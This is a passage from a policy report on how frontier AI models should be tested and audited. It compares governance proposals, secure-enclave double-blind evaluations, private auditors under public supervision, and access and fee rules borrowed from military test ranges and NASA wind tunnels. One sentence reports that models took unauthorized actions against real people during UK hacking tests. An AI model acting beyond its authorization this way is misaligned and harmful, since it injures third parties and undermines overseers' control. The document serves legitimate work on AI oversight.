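| Who runs the tests? | Developers and CAISI, with periodic reviews by certified assessors | Developers and an independent evaluator, perhaps a government one later |
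| Who judges the results? | Developers, after CAISI's recommendations | Developers and the evaluator, with review by an agency |
| Who can stop a release? | The developer | An agency, possibly only through a court |

Both proposals give the state a role in testing. OpenAI wants a government tester with classified computers, which is similar to part of the CAISI+ plan. The two companies differ most on whether anyone outside the developer could stop a release.

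### Criticism of OpenAI's blueprint

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, annotated OpenAI's proposal line by line in a version with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) objects above all to the missed-deadline rule, because the less capacity CAISI has, the more often models would be released without a completed evaluation. The rule does protect companies from an agency that never finishes, but Khan suggests a milder remedy, a time-limited extension. That seems clearly better for the most dangerous models, since neither publishing a warning nor suing the developer afterward prevents a catastrophe.

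Khan also points out that the developer would control much of the evidence. A developer would write its own safety framework, report on its own tests and decide what to leave out to protect security or trade secrets. The annual auditor, paid by the developer, would check whether the developer followed the framework, not whether the report was complete. Khan proposes giving a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy of each report and having someone other than the developer select the auditors.

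A third objection is to relying on private assessors, who mostly don't exist yet. Khan argues that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could assess them itself, perhaps sooner and more independently. This is persuasive for tests before major releases, which are few, but less so for tests during training, when each developer may produce many versions of a model. Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private assessors may make sense as the volume of testing grows.

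Khan's comments on cost weaken one argument for developer ownership. Running a finished model for tests takes much less compute than training it, so developers' huge stocks of chips give them less of an advantage in testing than in training.

OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this while CAISI still lacked working tests, the state rules would disappear before the federal ones could function.

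### The voluntary alternative

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier would avoid new legislation. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), they propose that developers voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before its general release. They published the proposal in May, about a month before Trump's order called for a similar voluntary framework.

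They start with the limits of the president's powers. The Defense Production Act lets a president collect information about industry and direct companies to prioritize defense contracts, but they think it is a poor basis for compulsory tests of AI models. Voluntary tests could still be useful. If CAISI found that a model threatened important computer systems, it could warn the cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA might then be able to use an emergency fund to help local governments and businesses look for weaknesses and protect their networks before the model came out.

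Ball and Frazier expect developers to agree because refusing would look terrible if attacks followed, and because cooperation might prevent compulsory tests. CEPA, another think tank, also favors voluntary vetting because it sees the US hindering its own AI economy as the greatest risk.

This approach is quick to set up and easy to change, and CAISI would still do the testing. It works best with companies that care about their reputation in Washington. A developer that cared less, or that expected a bad result, could decline to be tested. The government can apply pressure in other ways, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June, but these lack the published rules and court review that a testing law could provide.

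OpenAI once took a position closer to Ball and Frazier's. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, cites an earlier comment in which the company said voluntary commitments should be enough for pre-deployment testing. By June 2026 it was asking Congress to require a government evaluation of the most capable models.

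## The case for dividing the work between developers, private testers and the state

Supporters of a divided system want to choose a tester for each task, instead of giving all the work to a public facility or leaving it all with developers. For example, a private firm could check a model's answers to public chemistry questions, while the state ran the tests that need classified data.

Supporters of dividing the work disagree about who should run which tests. Some would let only the state run tests that need access to a model's internals, while others would let licensed private auditors run them.

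### Lessons from nine regulated industries

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared how governments and private firms share the work of inspection in nine industries, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. They split an audit into three tasks: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. For each task, they suggest that policymakers take three steps:

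1. Judge how critical the task is. It is more critical if the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, if the information is sensitive, or if a company's claims are expensive to verify. Critical tasks should go to a public body or to auditors it appoints.
2. If the task is less critical, ask who can do it efficiently. A large number of routine tests favors private firms.
3. Pick the auditors whose independence, skills, staff and access fit the answers.

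Stein and colleagues compared the industries by rating each as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on factors such as the severity of the risk, the sensitivity of the information and the concentration of the market, and then averaging the ratings.

| Industry | Average rating | Who does the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | Public bodies and plant staff collect evidence; public bodies judge it |
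| Aviation safety | 2.43 | Public bodies take a large part in all three tasks |
| Medical software | 2.29 | The regulator's specialists assess products directly |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Private auditors do most of the work |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Private auditors collect and judge evidence; public bodies check the auditors |
| Advanced AI | 1.7–2.86 | Little public testing in 2024 |

Aviation and nuclear cybersecurity support the first step, because a failure could kill people who had no say in the risk. Radio devices and company accounts support the second. There are too many kinds of radio device for a regulator to test them all, and a faulty device does limited harm.

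For AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in gray-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. A test team might combine officials, outside experts and senior staff from the developer. Private firms would run standard black-box benchmarks, audit developers' procedures for managing risk, and do most security audits. The government would accredit these firms and penalize poor work.

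The comparison cannot settle which industry AI resembles, which is what AI policy most needs from it, because the range for AI runs from just above financial securities (1.5) to above nuclear cybersecurity. Some of the measures behind the ratings are also crude. Stein and colleagues gauge public concern by counting Google News results, and uncertainty about risk partly by the length of the relevant technical standards. They acknowledge that they describe who audits whom but do not measure whether the audits work. Planes, for example, could be safe for reasons that have little to do with who inspects them.

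Aviation is a mixed example. Stein and colleagues rank it among the most publicly inspected industries, yet *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

Stein and colleagues' staffing estimate needs similar caution. They expect a public body in a country like the US to need hundreds of people for AI audits, more than the 80 to 150 technical staff in the CAISI+ plan. They reached this estimate by scaling other regulators' staff to the size of the AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. Under this scaling, the 40 people who work on nuclear cybersecurity become 1,250 to 2,000, and aviation's 1,800 become 600 to 900. They call the figures rough, and because the method can multiply one regulator's staff by 50 and halve another's, it probably supports no estimate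 more precise than "hundreds".

In industries such as aviation and health care, public bodies learned from their access to companies, wrote standard guidelines and gradually let private auditors do more of the testing. A government might likewise run a new kind of AI test itself for a few years, then hand it over to private auditors once the method was routine.

### Who should write the tests

Dividing the work also means deciding who writes each test, since the writer need not be the one who runs it. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford-led memo, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues adapt Stein and colleagues' approach to this question. They consider four arrangements: a public body writes the test alone, writes it with hired experts, pays a third party to write it independently, or leaves it to the AI company.

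Deciding who should write a test takes two steps. The first is to identify who has the expertise, money, security clearance and model access the test requires. The second is to choose among them by speed, independence, and whether a government could tell if the finished test didn't work. The last criterion matters most for companies, because a company with a reason to write an easy test is less dangerous if someone else can tell that the test is too easy.

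The memo works through three examples:

- For a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, the writers may need classified information and deep access to the model. Public bodies should write it themselves.
- A second test would measure how much a model helps people with biological weapons work using unclassified information, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Here experts in biology are scarce but secrecy matters less, so governments should pay several third parties to write tests, and perhaps require companies to write some that outsiders can verify.
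- Black-box tests of hacking ability should follow the same pattern, because there is plenty of expertise outside government and most of the information is not classified.

The United States has taken the opposite approach to testing for hacking, with the classified benchmarks that Trump ordered in June 2026. UK AISI argues that state-backed testers can build national security information into their tests, and the NSA surely knows about attacks that private firms don't. But because the tests are secret, outsiders can't judge how much this knowledge improves them.

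Thurnherr and colleagues also see risks in relying on the state alone. If a government cut its testing body's budget and nobody else could write tests, the whole system would suffer. They would like public bodies to build up a market of private test writers and act as brokers for them, for example by negotiating access to models. A small evaluator would then depend less on staying friendly with the company it tests.

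### How outsiders can test on machines they don't own

Dividing the work requires a way for outsiders to test a model while it stays with the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the usual methods, such as sending questions to the developer's servers or working in its building, protect the developer better than the tester. The developer could read the tester's questions and, perhaps by accident, train on them.

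A secure enclave could protect both sides. It is hardware that encrypts the data it holds in memory so that even the company operating the machine cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides can inspect the software beforehand and compare its fingerprint with the one the chip signed. If the two match, each side knows which program will handle its data. Barring a security flaw, the operator and the chip manufacturer would have to work together to cheat.

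In 2024, UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this out on a small scale. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the trial, which went roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic and UK AISI each set up their own servers. Anthropic supplied a model and UK AISI supplied test data, and each also made a fake version in the same format.
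2. The partners set up an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with one of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, and installed OpenMined's PySyft software on it.
3. A researcher used the fake versions to write a test program, then submitted it with rules for how it could use the real model and data.
4. Staff on both sides reviewed and approved the program. They could also check the enclave's fingerprint.
5. The real model and data went into the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave ran the program, sent the results to the researcher and shut down, deleting what was left.

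The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, about 4 percent of the total. People spent the rest of the time reading and approving things.

The trial used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, so nobody had a real secret at stake. It therefore couldn't show whether a company would trust an enclave with a valuable model, or whether a government would trust one with dangerous questions. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial missed the "central milestone" for this reason.

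It also exposed the model's full architecture to the researcher and UK AISI's evaluation code to Anthropic (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*). It did not test a cluster of enclaves, where the timing of messages between chips might reveal details of the model.

### The 2026 pilots with real secrets

Google DeepMind announced a more realistic version in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model whose weights are not public. One tester, AVERI, a non-profit research institute for AI auditing, used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. The other tester, Singapore's AI safety institute, used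 its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The enclave prevented the testers from seeing the model weights and Google from seeing the test questions. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. This went well beyond the 2024 trial because both sides had confidential material to protect.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) also describes a way for each side to hide parts of its program, as long as the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave. Google couldn't fully meet this condition because rewriting its software would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI accepted that some of the code would stay closed to inspection.

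The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what software it was running. Google owned the model too and was not supposed to see the questions, so the testers could not assume, as testers normally can, that the cloud company had little reason to cheat. There is no sign that Google looked. But an enclave on another company's cloud, or on a public machine, would have given the testers a stronger guarantee, which is one of the better reasons for someone other than the developer to own test equipment.

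The pilots were also small in scale. They used a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to have trillions of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Storing one trillion parameters at one byte each takes 1,000 gigabytes, which requires at least 13 such chips, and running the model takes more memory. Neither pilot tried running an agent for hours against a cyber range, which would be harder than collecting answers to questions.

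Trask and colleagues think the main bottleneck is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. Computing speed is less of a problem, since the encryption adds less than 5 percent to the work.

Under this design, who owns the machine matters less. Either side can start the enclave and pay for it, and the only special power this brings is the ability to switch it off, which could still matter if a test were going badly for the developer. The developer also has to approve the test program before it runs, and better encryption removes one excuse for refusing but cannot compel approval. Beers and Toner therefore want laws that would make companies accept important research they would rather decline.

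Much more secure test infrastructure is possible than companies have put in place. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators still had only black-box access, often the same access any customer has.

### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do most of the work, with governments supervising them. Auditors would use non-public information to check the safety and security claims of companies with the most advanced models. They would examine the whole company as well as its models, because an audit limited to the public model could miss a riskier version that only employees use.

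The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors accept more of what the company tells them without checking it. At the highest, they should be able to detect deliberate deception.

| Level | Length | Access to the model | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Mostly black-box | $300,000–600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
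| 2. Moderate | Months | Gray-box | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | White-box | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | White-box, with checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for every company near the frontier and level 2 audits as a near-term goal for the leading developers. One level 2 audit a year for each of five leading developers would cost at least about $5 million in total, half of CAISI's budget. The estimates are rough, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 depend on large investments soon.

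The paper gives two main reasons for using private auditors. Governments struggle to hire and retain specialists and to keep up with new models. A government that regulated AI, bought it for its armed forces and ran all the audits would also hold a great deal of power over the technology. However, several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that test AI models, including AVERI, Apollo Research and METR, and might gain from a market in audits.

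This plan would let private auditors do white-box work that Stein and colleagues want public bodies to be directly involved in. The two positions are closer than they look, because Stein and colleagues would accept private experts appointed by a public body, and Brundage and colleagues expect to need government involvement at level 4. Arguably, the kind of secret involved should decide who does the testing. Weights are a commercial secret as well as a security risk, and a private auditor can examine them under guard. But the state has to control any test that uses knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon, even a black-box test, because that knowledge is a state secret.

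### Who answers for a missed danger

The main objection to dividing the work is that nobody may be accountable for the result. Suppose a model passes its tests and then helps criminals shut down a hospital. The developer could truthfully say that an accredited auditor approved its safeguards, the auditor that it tested the version it received with the access it had, and the government that it ran only the classified tests.

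The question of who is responsible can arise before a model's release, as it did in the incidents involving Anthropic and Irregular, a private testing company. State testers face the same question. During UK AISI's hacking tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). UK AISI changed its test procedures afterward.

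Brundage and colleagues would make one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work. That auditor might have to sign the findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. An "auditor of auditors" would inspect the audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

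This would make it much clearer who is to blame for a careless audit, but it would not solve every problem. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditors have continued to struggle with conflicts of interest since the board's creation. A lead auditor is also responsible only for the audit, so the law would have to assign responsibility for the decision to release the model separately.

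Efforts to attract more private testers could weaken accountability further. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies might temporarily take on testers' legal liability so that fewer are afraid to enter the field. Taxpayers would then pay for a private firm's mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would give some legal protection only to auditors who follow established good practice. This seems safer because a careless auditor could still be sued.

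## Who may use a test facility, and on what terms

A shared public facility for testing AI would have to choose among its users: developers, government agencies, private evaluators and university researchers, perhaps from several countries. The United States has faced the same choice with other expensive test equipment since the 1940s and has settled it in different ways. The military has priority at its own test ranges. Private companies have priority by law at some government wind tunnels. Scientists compete for time at the Energy Department's research facilities, which judge their proposals on merit.

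### Military test ranges

The Major Range and Test Facility Base (MRTFB) is the Defense Department's set of shared test sites. In 2002 it had 19 members, including the White Sands Missile Range, an undersea test center and a command that checks whether military information systems work together. The department sizes and runs these sites for its own tests, but it may admit others with a valid need. The department's directive *Major Range and Test Facility Base (MRTFB)* (2002), reissued in 2007, lists other federal agencies, state and local governments, allied governments and defense contractors as possible users. Commercial companies may also use the sites under a separate law.

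Outside users get whatever range time the military can spare. Their use must not raise the department's costs, and planners must ignore it when they decide how big a range should be.

The Department of Defense's own programs must also wait their turn to use its test ranges. Under the department's *Management and Operation of the Major Range and Test Facility Base* (2010), as amended in 2018, a range may not favor a program because of the service or agency that sponsors it. For example, an Air Force range can't delay an Army missile test merely because the Army sponsors it. Under the 2002 directive, schedulers also had to allow for fixed dates, such as launch windows, and keep delays to lower-priority projects short.

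A commercial user signs a contract with the range. The range's commander must make sure that the range doesn't compete with private American firms, for example by having the company certify that no commercial supplier offers what it needs. The commander can stop a commercial test that would endanger public health, property or national security, but must give the company the reasons in writing.

If two military programs want the same week, they can take the scheduling dispute up the chain of command and finally to the director of the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees all the ranges. If one side is a company or another outsider, the commander's decision is final.

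These rules would suit an AI facility that mainly ran classified government tests, but they would suit private evaluators badly. If planners ignored outside demand when they bought chips, evaluators' access would depend on how busy the government was, and they would probably get no time in the weeks before a major release, when their work matters most. The rule against competing with private industry could also keep them out, because anyone can rent AI chips from a cloud company. But some cloud companies, such as Google, also develop AI models. A fairer version of the rule would exclude evaluators only if they could get the same service from a supplier with no stake in the result.

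### How government wind tunnels came to serve industry

At the end of the Second World War, American engineers discovered that Germany was well ahead of them in high-speed wind tunnels. *Model Research* (Roland, 1985) describes the scramble that followed. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, planned a national center for supersonic research, while the Army Air Forces planned a rival one. Aircraft manufacturers were unable or unwilling to pay for supersonic tunnels themselves. They also feared that a government agency with such tunnels would take over the development of new aircraft, which they regarded as their job.

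Neither plan had much chance in Congress without the manufacturers' support. In 1946 a panel under Arthur Raymond of Douglas Aircraft therefore combined the two and added tunnels that companies could use, at a total cost of more than $2 billion. After three years of argument, Congress authorized only about $250 million, in a law that included the Unitary Wind Tunnel Plan Act of 1949.

NACA got a new wind tunnel for each of its three laboratories instead of the research center it had wanted, and the House Armed Services Committee insisted that the tunnels serve companies developing aircraft and missiles. The access rule is still in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Government staff run the tunnels, but the tunnels are "available primarily to industry", and tests have to fit industry's requirements. Whoever allocates tunnel time must also consider the public interest and the needs of each armed service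 and of civilians.

The National Academies' *U.S. Response to Changing Facility Requirements* cites history of this kind as a precedent for the government fully funding test facilities that industry needs. It helped that the interests of government and industry overlapped. Private companies built the F-111 fighter, the C-5A transport and the B-1 bomber for the Air Force, and the National Park Service mentions all three among the aircraft tested in the wind tunnels at NASA's Ames center in California.

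Giving industry priority also hurt NACA less than it had feared. Priority hurts other users only when a facility is full, and according to Roland, companies never used the tunnels so heavily that NACA's own researchers ran short of time.

AI developers have less reason to want such a deal than aircraft makers did in 1946. An aircraft maker then could hardly develop a supersonic plane without a supersonic wind tunnel, while AI developers already own the most expensive equipment. A government could still benefit them by offering tests that use classified information, or results that customers trust more than the developer's own, but developers can sell their models without either.

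### How NASA protected company data

Manufacturers worried about their secrets as well as their place in the queue. Some complained that NACA was careless with proprietary information. Its technical committees were a particular risk because an engineer who sat on one could learn about a rival firm's work.

NASA later set out its terms in a public regulation. In the version in force in January 2008, a company applied by letter and then met NASA staff to explain why the test was technically necessary and why it needed a NASA tunnel. It also had to analyze the hazards its model could pose to the tunnel and the staff. The NASA center kept a file of all requests and their outcomes. Foreign companies could rarely use the tunnels unless their work related to American government or industry interests. If an American company had foreign partners, it had to disclose what they stood to gain.

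NASA's employees or contractors normally ran the test, but the company could choose the order and number of runs and change its plans as results came in, within its allotted time and safety limits. NASA then produced one set of final results, which became the company's property. If NASA needed to see them again, it had to borrow a copy and return it. This protected companies better than a promise of secrecy alone, because an agency that keeps no copy of the results is much less likely to leak them.

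If a government agency had requested the test, however, both the company and the agency received the results, and NASA could show them to others only if the agency agreed.

Companies that rent out their own wind tunnels also have to reassure customers that their data will be protected. Lockheed Martin's *Users Manual 2026* (2026) offers customers complete protection of their proprietary data at the company's low-speed tunnel in Georgia, including a nondisclosure agreement and control over who may enter. A developer-owned facility for AI could make the same offer to rival developers, but those rivals would probably want more than a contract before putting an unreleased model's weights on a competitor's machines.

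NASA (2008) abolished its regulation that July because it contained errors and conflicted with other guidance, leaving priorities, charges and procedures to internal policies and tunnel manuals. Manuals are easier to update, but an agency can change them with little warning to users. Industry's right to use the 1949 tunnels survived because it was in a statute. An AI facility's main access rules should likewise be in a law or regulation, with only the operating details in a handbook.

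### The Energy Department's bargain on publication

The Energy Department's Office of Science funs more than two dozen "user facilities", including powerful X-ray and neutron sources, nanoscience centers and supercomputers. Few universities could afford such machines on their own. Researchers of any nationality from universities, companies and other laboratories can apply for time, although foreign visitors may need security approval.

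An applicant writes a proposal that explains the scientific question, the planned experiment and the time it needs. Outside specialists then score the proposals, mainly on scientific merit, while the facility's staff check that the experiments are safe and feasible. The best proposals get time until none is left. At the department's leading supercomputer centers, most of the time goes to the winners of annual competitions, but each center's director reserves a smaller share for urgent or exploratory projects.

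Users who intend to publish their results pay nothing for their time on the machine, while those who want to keep them private pay the full cost of the work. It is reasonable for taxpayers to help pay for published findings because they are a public good, but a company that keeps its findings to itself also keeps most of the benefit.

Subsidizing tests only for users who agree to publish their results would work well for university researchers and non-profit evaluators, who have little money and usually want to publish. It would put much less pressure on a large developer. If the full cost of a test is $200,000, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue could keep an embarrassing result private for 0.04 percent of that revenue. Charging the full cost saves taxpayers from subsidizing private testing, but it won't get the result published.

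Peer review would also be too slow for some AI tests. It works well for picking the most informative experiments from a large pool when an experiment that misses one round can go into the next, but a government that has an unreleased model for 30 days can't wait for a panel to meet. Reviewers could also be hard to find, since many of the people who know enough to judge a proposal work for the developers.

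### Who ran the models in AI's joint exercises

Users of a test range, wind tunnel or X-ray source normally bring the object they want to study, such as a missile, a model wing or a crystal, but a private AI evaluator usually wants to test a model that belongs to someone else. Computing time is useless to the evaluator unless the developer supplies the model or has already published its weights.

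Published weights don't guarantee testers equal roles, though. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, involving ten institutes in all. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot. The second, in February 2025, tested models in ten languages and on cybersecurity tasks. The third, in July 2025, was the exercise on AI agents for which Kenya wrote tasks about fraud.

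Institutes ran models themselves in all eight recorded roles where they led an exercise or part of one, but in only five of the 14 recorded supporting roles. National wealth doesn't fully explain the difference, because Canada, like Kenya, has no record of running a model in any of the exercises. Access to the models doesn't explain it in the multilingual tests either, because Singapore ran the main tests on Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, open-weight models that other institutes could also have obtained.

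This division of work might affect the quality of a test. In the agent exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the scoring model. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but the scoring followed Singapore's framework. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of authority caused the mistakes. The multilingual exercise suggests that the link isn't simple, because the automated scorer did worst in Japanese, disagreeing with people 18.9 percent of the time, even though Japan helped lead that exercise.

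Among the twelve African projects, teams that controlled only the design gained at most partial independence. The only two teams rated high for independence also controlled their resources.

The amount of computing power doesn't seem to have determined the ratings. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, was one of the two rated high, with about 20 hours of chip time paid for by a foundation grant. Lelapa AI, a South African company, had eight high-end chips through free Microsoft credits but was rated only partly independent, because Microsoft could withdraw the credits.

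The sample is very small, and the link between independence and control of resources is partly built into the definitions. Adan and colleagues call this link a documented pattern rather than a statistical result. Their public sources may omit some of the supporting institutes' work, and Canada and Kenya may have chosen not to run models. Two of the three joint exercises are also among the twelve African projects, so they are not a separate check on the African findings.

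Still, access rules can usefully distinguish between support that a provider can withdraw and support that it can't. An evaluator could gain a good deal of independence without owning a machine if a public facility guaranteed it a fixed amount of time and let it decide how to use that time. NASA's wind tunnel regulation came close to this, since companies directed tests that NASA's staff carried out.

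Companies' own research programs offer researchers much less security. None of the programs in the study renews support automatically, and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, depended on five short-term sources of support.

### Draft rules for an AI test facility

Suppose that a government built a facility for its own AI tests and wanted to open it to developers and outside evaluators. Its access rules might read as follows:

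1. Government agencies, allied governments, developers, private evaluators and academic researchers may apply. They must explain why they need this facility. Anyone who wants to test another party's model must show that the developer agrees, that a law requires access or that the weights are public.
2. Tests with a release date or legal deadline go first. Outside specialists rank the other applications on merit. The facility reserves a fifth of its time for private evaluators and researchers.
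3. The facility gives the results to the user and does not keep a copy. It may not show one user's models, questions or results to another without permission.
4. Users who publish their results within six months pay nothing, and those who keep them private pay the full cost. The facility publishes a list of all the tests it has run. It tells the responsible government agency about any severe danger, whoever paid for the test.
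5. The facility gives written reasons when it refuses, delays or stops a test. Any user may appeal to a panel that does not report to the facility's director.

The MRTFB is the best precedent for the list of eligible users, especially for admitting allied governments. The duty to explain why the facility is needed comes from NASA, which required it of companies that wanted to use its tunnels. A range commander may ask a commercial user for something similar but doesn't have to. For foreign companies, NASA's case-by-case review seems a better model than the Energy Department's openness to all nationalities, because an AI facility might hold other companies' weights. The condition that another party's model may be tested only with its developer's agreement has no real precedent at the ranges or tunnels. It is also the weakest part of the draft, since a developer could block an unwelcome evaluator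 by refusing to agree, and only a law could change that.

Putting urgent tests first follows the ranges' allowance for launch windows, and ranking the rest on merit follows the Energy Department's practice. The ranges' ban on favoring a particular sponsor could become a ban on favoring a particular developer. The reserved share resembles the time that supercomputer directors hold back, and is needed because tests with deadlines could otherwise fill the whole calendar. If the facility can run tests for 50 weeks a year, and five developers each release three major models that need two weeks apiece, these tests take 30 weeks. If each developer releases five models, the tests take all 50 weeks. Reserving ten weeks would then keep the facility open to others, but five of the 25 models would have to wait or go elsewhere.

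NASA's single set of results supports the confidentiality rule, but NASA dealt with one company that owned both the model and the results. An AI facility would often have to protect an outside evaluator's questions as well as the developer's weights. The facility might also need to re-examine an old test after an accident, and if the user held the only set of results, it would have to trust the user to return them unaltered. It could keep a digital fingerprint of the results file to check whether anyone had changed it.

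The two prices in the fourth rule come from the Energy Department. A user should still qualify for free time if its published results leave out details that would help an attacker. Otherwise the rule would reward people for publishing working attacks. The public list of tests has a precedent at NACA. Aircraft companies pressed NACA for years to publish an annual list of its research projects, and Roland points out that the list let them see whether it had suppressed one. A list of AI tests would similarly show when a developer had tested a model but not reported the result.

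The duty to report severe dangers has weaker support. When a government agency requested a wind tunnel test, NASA sent the agency the results, but it had no such rule for tests that companies requested and paid for. Military ranges must alert the National Military Command Center if an accident or stray missile could have international consequences. That duty covers accidents during a test, not worrying results. Extending it to results would discourage some developers from using the facility voluntarily, which is a serious drawback if they can test in private instead. But a public facility that learned of a severe danger and couldn't tell the government would be hard to defend.

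The precedents are mostly poor models for handling appeals. The ranges give companies written reasons when they stop a test, which is worth copying, but only military users can take a scheduling dispute to a higher authority. Outside evaluators of AI need a right of appeal more than military users do, because their findings may embarrass a developer or the officials who run the facility. A panel hearing these appeals would have to decide within days, since an evaluator gains little from winning after the model is on sale. If the facility stopped a test for safety reasons, the test should stay stopped until the panel rules.

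## How test ranges and wind tunnels have charged their users

Under the draft rules for an AI facility, users who keep their results private would pay the full cost of their tests. That cost is hard to work out because much of a test facility's spending isn't tied to any particular test. A wind tunnel, for example, needs guards, maintenance and new instruments even when nobody is using it.

Indirect costs are the costs of keeping a facility open and modern, regardless of who uses it. Direct costs come from a particular test, such as staff hours and materials. Under full cost recovery, user fees have to cover both. American military ranges mostly charge their military users only for direct costs, while NASA chose full cost recovery for its wind tunnels. Both the ranges and NASA have struggled to pay for upkeep.

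### Why each departure raises the price

With full cost recovery, the price of a test is

p = v + F/n

where v is the direct cost of one test, F is the facility's fixed cost for the year and n is the number of tests. Suppose that F is $20 million and v is $50,000.

| Tests a year | Each test's share of the fixed cost | Price per test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 80 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
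| 60 | $333,000 | $383,000 |

If 20 of the 100 users leave, the other 80 pay $50,000 more for the same test. Some of them may then leave, which would raise the price again.

Full cost recovery also turns away users whom the facility could serve cheaply. A university team that can afford $150,000 won't book a test priced at $250,000, even if the test would add only $50,000 to the facility's costs. At $150,000, the team's fee would have covered that added cost and left $100,000 for the facility's fixed costs.

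Whether the price stabilizes depends on how users react to it. Suppose that each $25,000 increase drives away ten of the original 100 users. At $275,000, 90 users remain and each contributes $225,000 toward fixed costs, or about $20.3 million in total, which is enough to cover the facility's $20 million in fixed costs. Now suppose that a rival opens and takes a tenth of the facility's users at every price. The facility can then raise $18 million toward its fixed costs at $250,000, $18.2 million at $275,000 and $18 million at $300,000. No single price covers the $20 million, and increases beyond $275,000 widen the deficit.

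### Free ranges and expensive ranges

Before 1974, the Defense Department's test ranges had no common policy on fees. Some were almost free to use because the parent military service paid the bills, others charged users the full cost, and many combined the two approaches. A working group reported in 1971 that these differences had kept some weapons programs from using the best facility for their tests, according to *An Assessment of the Uniform Funding Policy of DoD Directive 3200.11*, a thesis by two Air Force captains (Soileau and Swanson, 1980). A program manager on a tight budget had an obvious reason to pick an almost free range over a more suitable one that charged full cost, even though the government was paying for both.

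A second group compared four policies and recommended that users pay direct costs. The department adopted this "uniform funding policy" on July 1, 1974, at 18 of its 26 major facilities. Military and other federal users paid the direct costs of their tests, except military wages, and all other users paid the full cost.

For most users, this reduced the price to roughly the variable cost of a test, with no share of the fixed costs added, so one program's departure no longer made tests more expensive for the rest. But the military services still had to pay the fixed costs from their own budgets, where those costs competed with new weapons for funding.

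Test ranges often lost that competition. In fiscal year 1987 they asked for $578 million for improvements and modernization and got $240 million, or 42 percent, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *User Charges and Resource Management at Major Range and Test Facilities* (1989). Auditors visited five ranges and found that four had made up for missing money by relabeling indirect costs as direct ones. Over two years, the four wrongly charged military users $25 million. Two Air Force ranges accounted for $16.4 million of this. They billed users for maintaining shared equipment and, under one Air Force rule, for "equivalent lease costs", a kind of rent on equipment a range already owned.

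The $25 million was only about 2 percent of what the four ranges charged their users, and the auditors accepted that the ranges legitimately needed the money. Senior Pentagon officials had tacitly approved the practice. The Army defended its rule as a reasonable reading of department policy.

Even genuine direct costs can be higher than necessary. At the Air Force Flight Test Center in California, a contractor assigned 14 people to two radar sites that the auditors thought needed seven, and users paid an extra $474,650 in one year as a result. A range that can pass on all its direct costs has little reason to reduce them, so somebody else has to check whether they are reasonable.

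### Section 232 and the audit of 2008

The Pentagon responded to the shortfall with a central fund for test equipment and added $1.5 billion to it for fiscal years 1990 to 1994, but the relief was temporary. During the 1990s the department let ranges charge users for more of their operating costs, the military services cut the ranges' own funding, and user fees rose, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Reimbursable Fees at the Major Range and Test Facility Bases* (2008).

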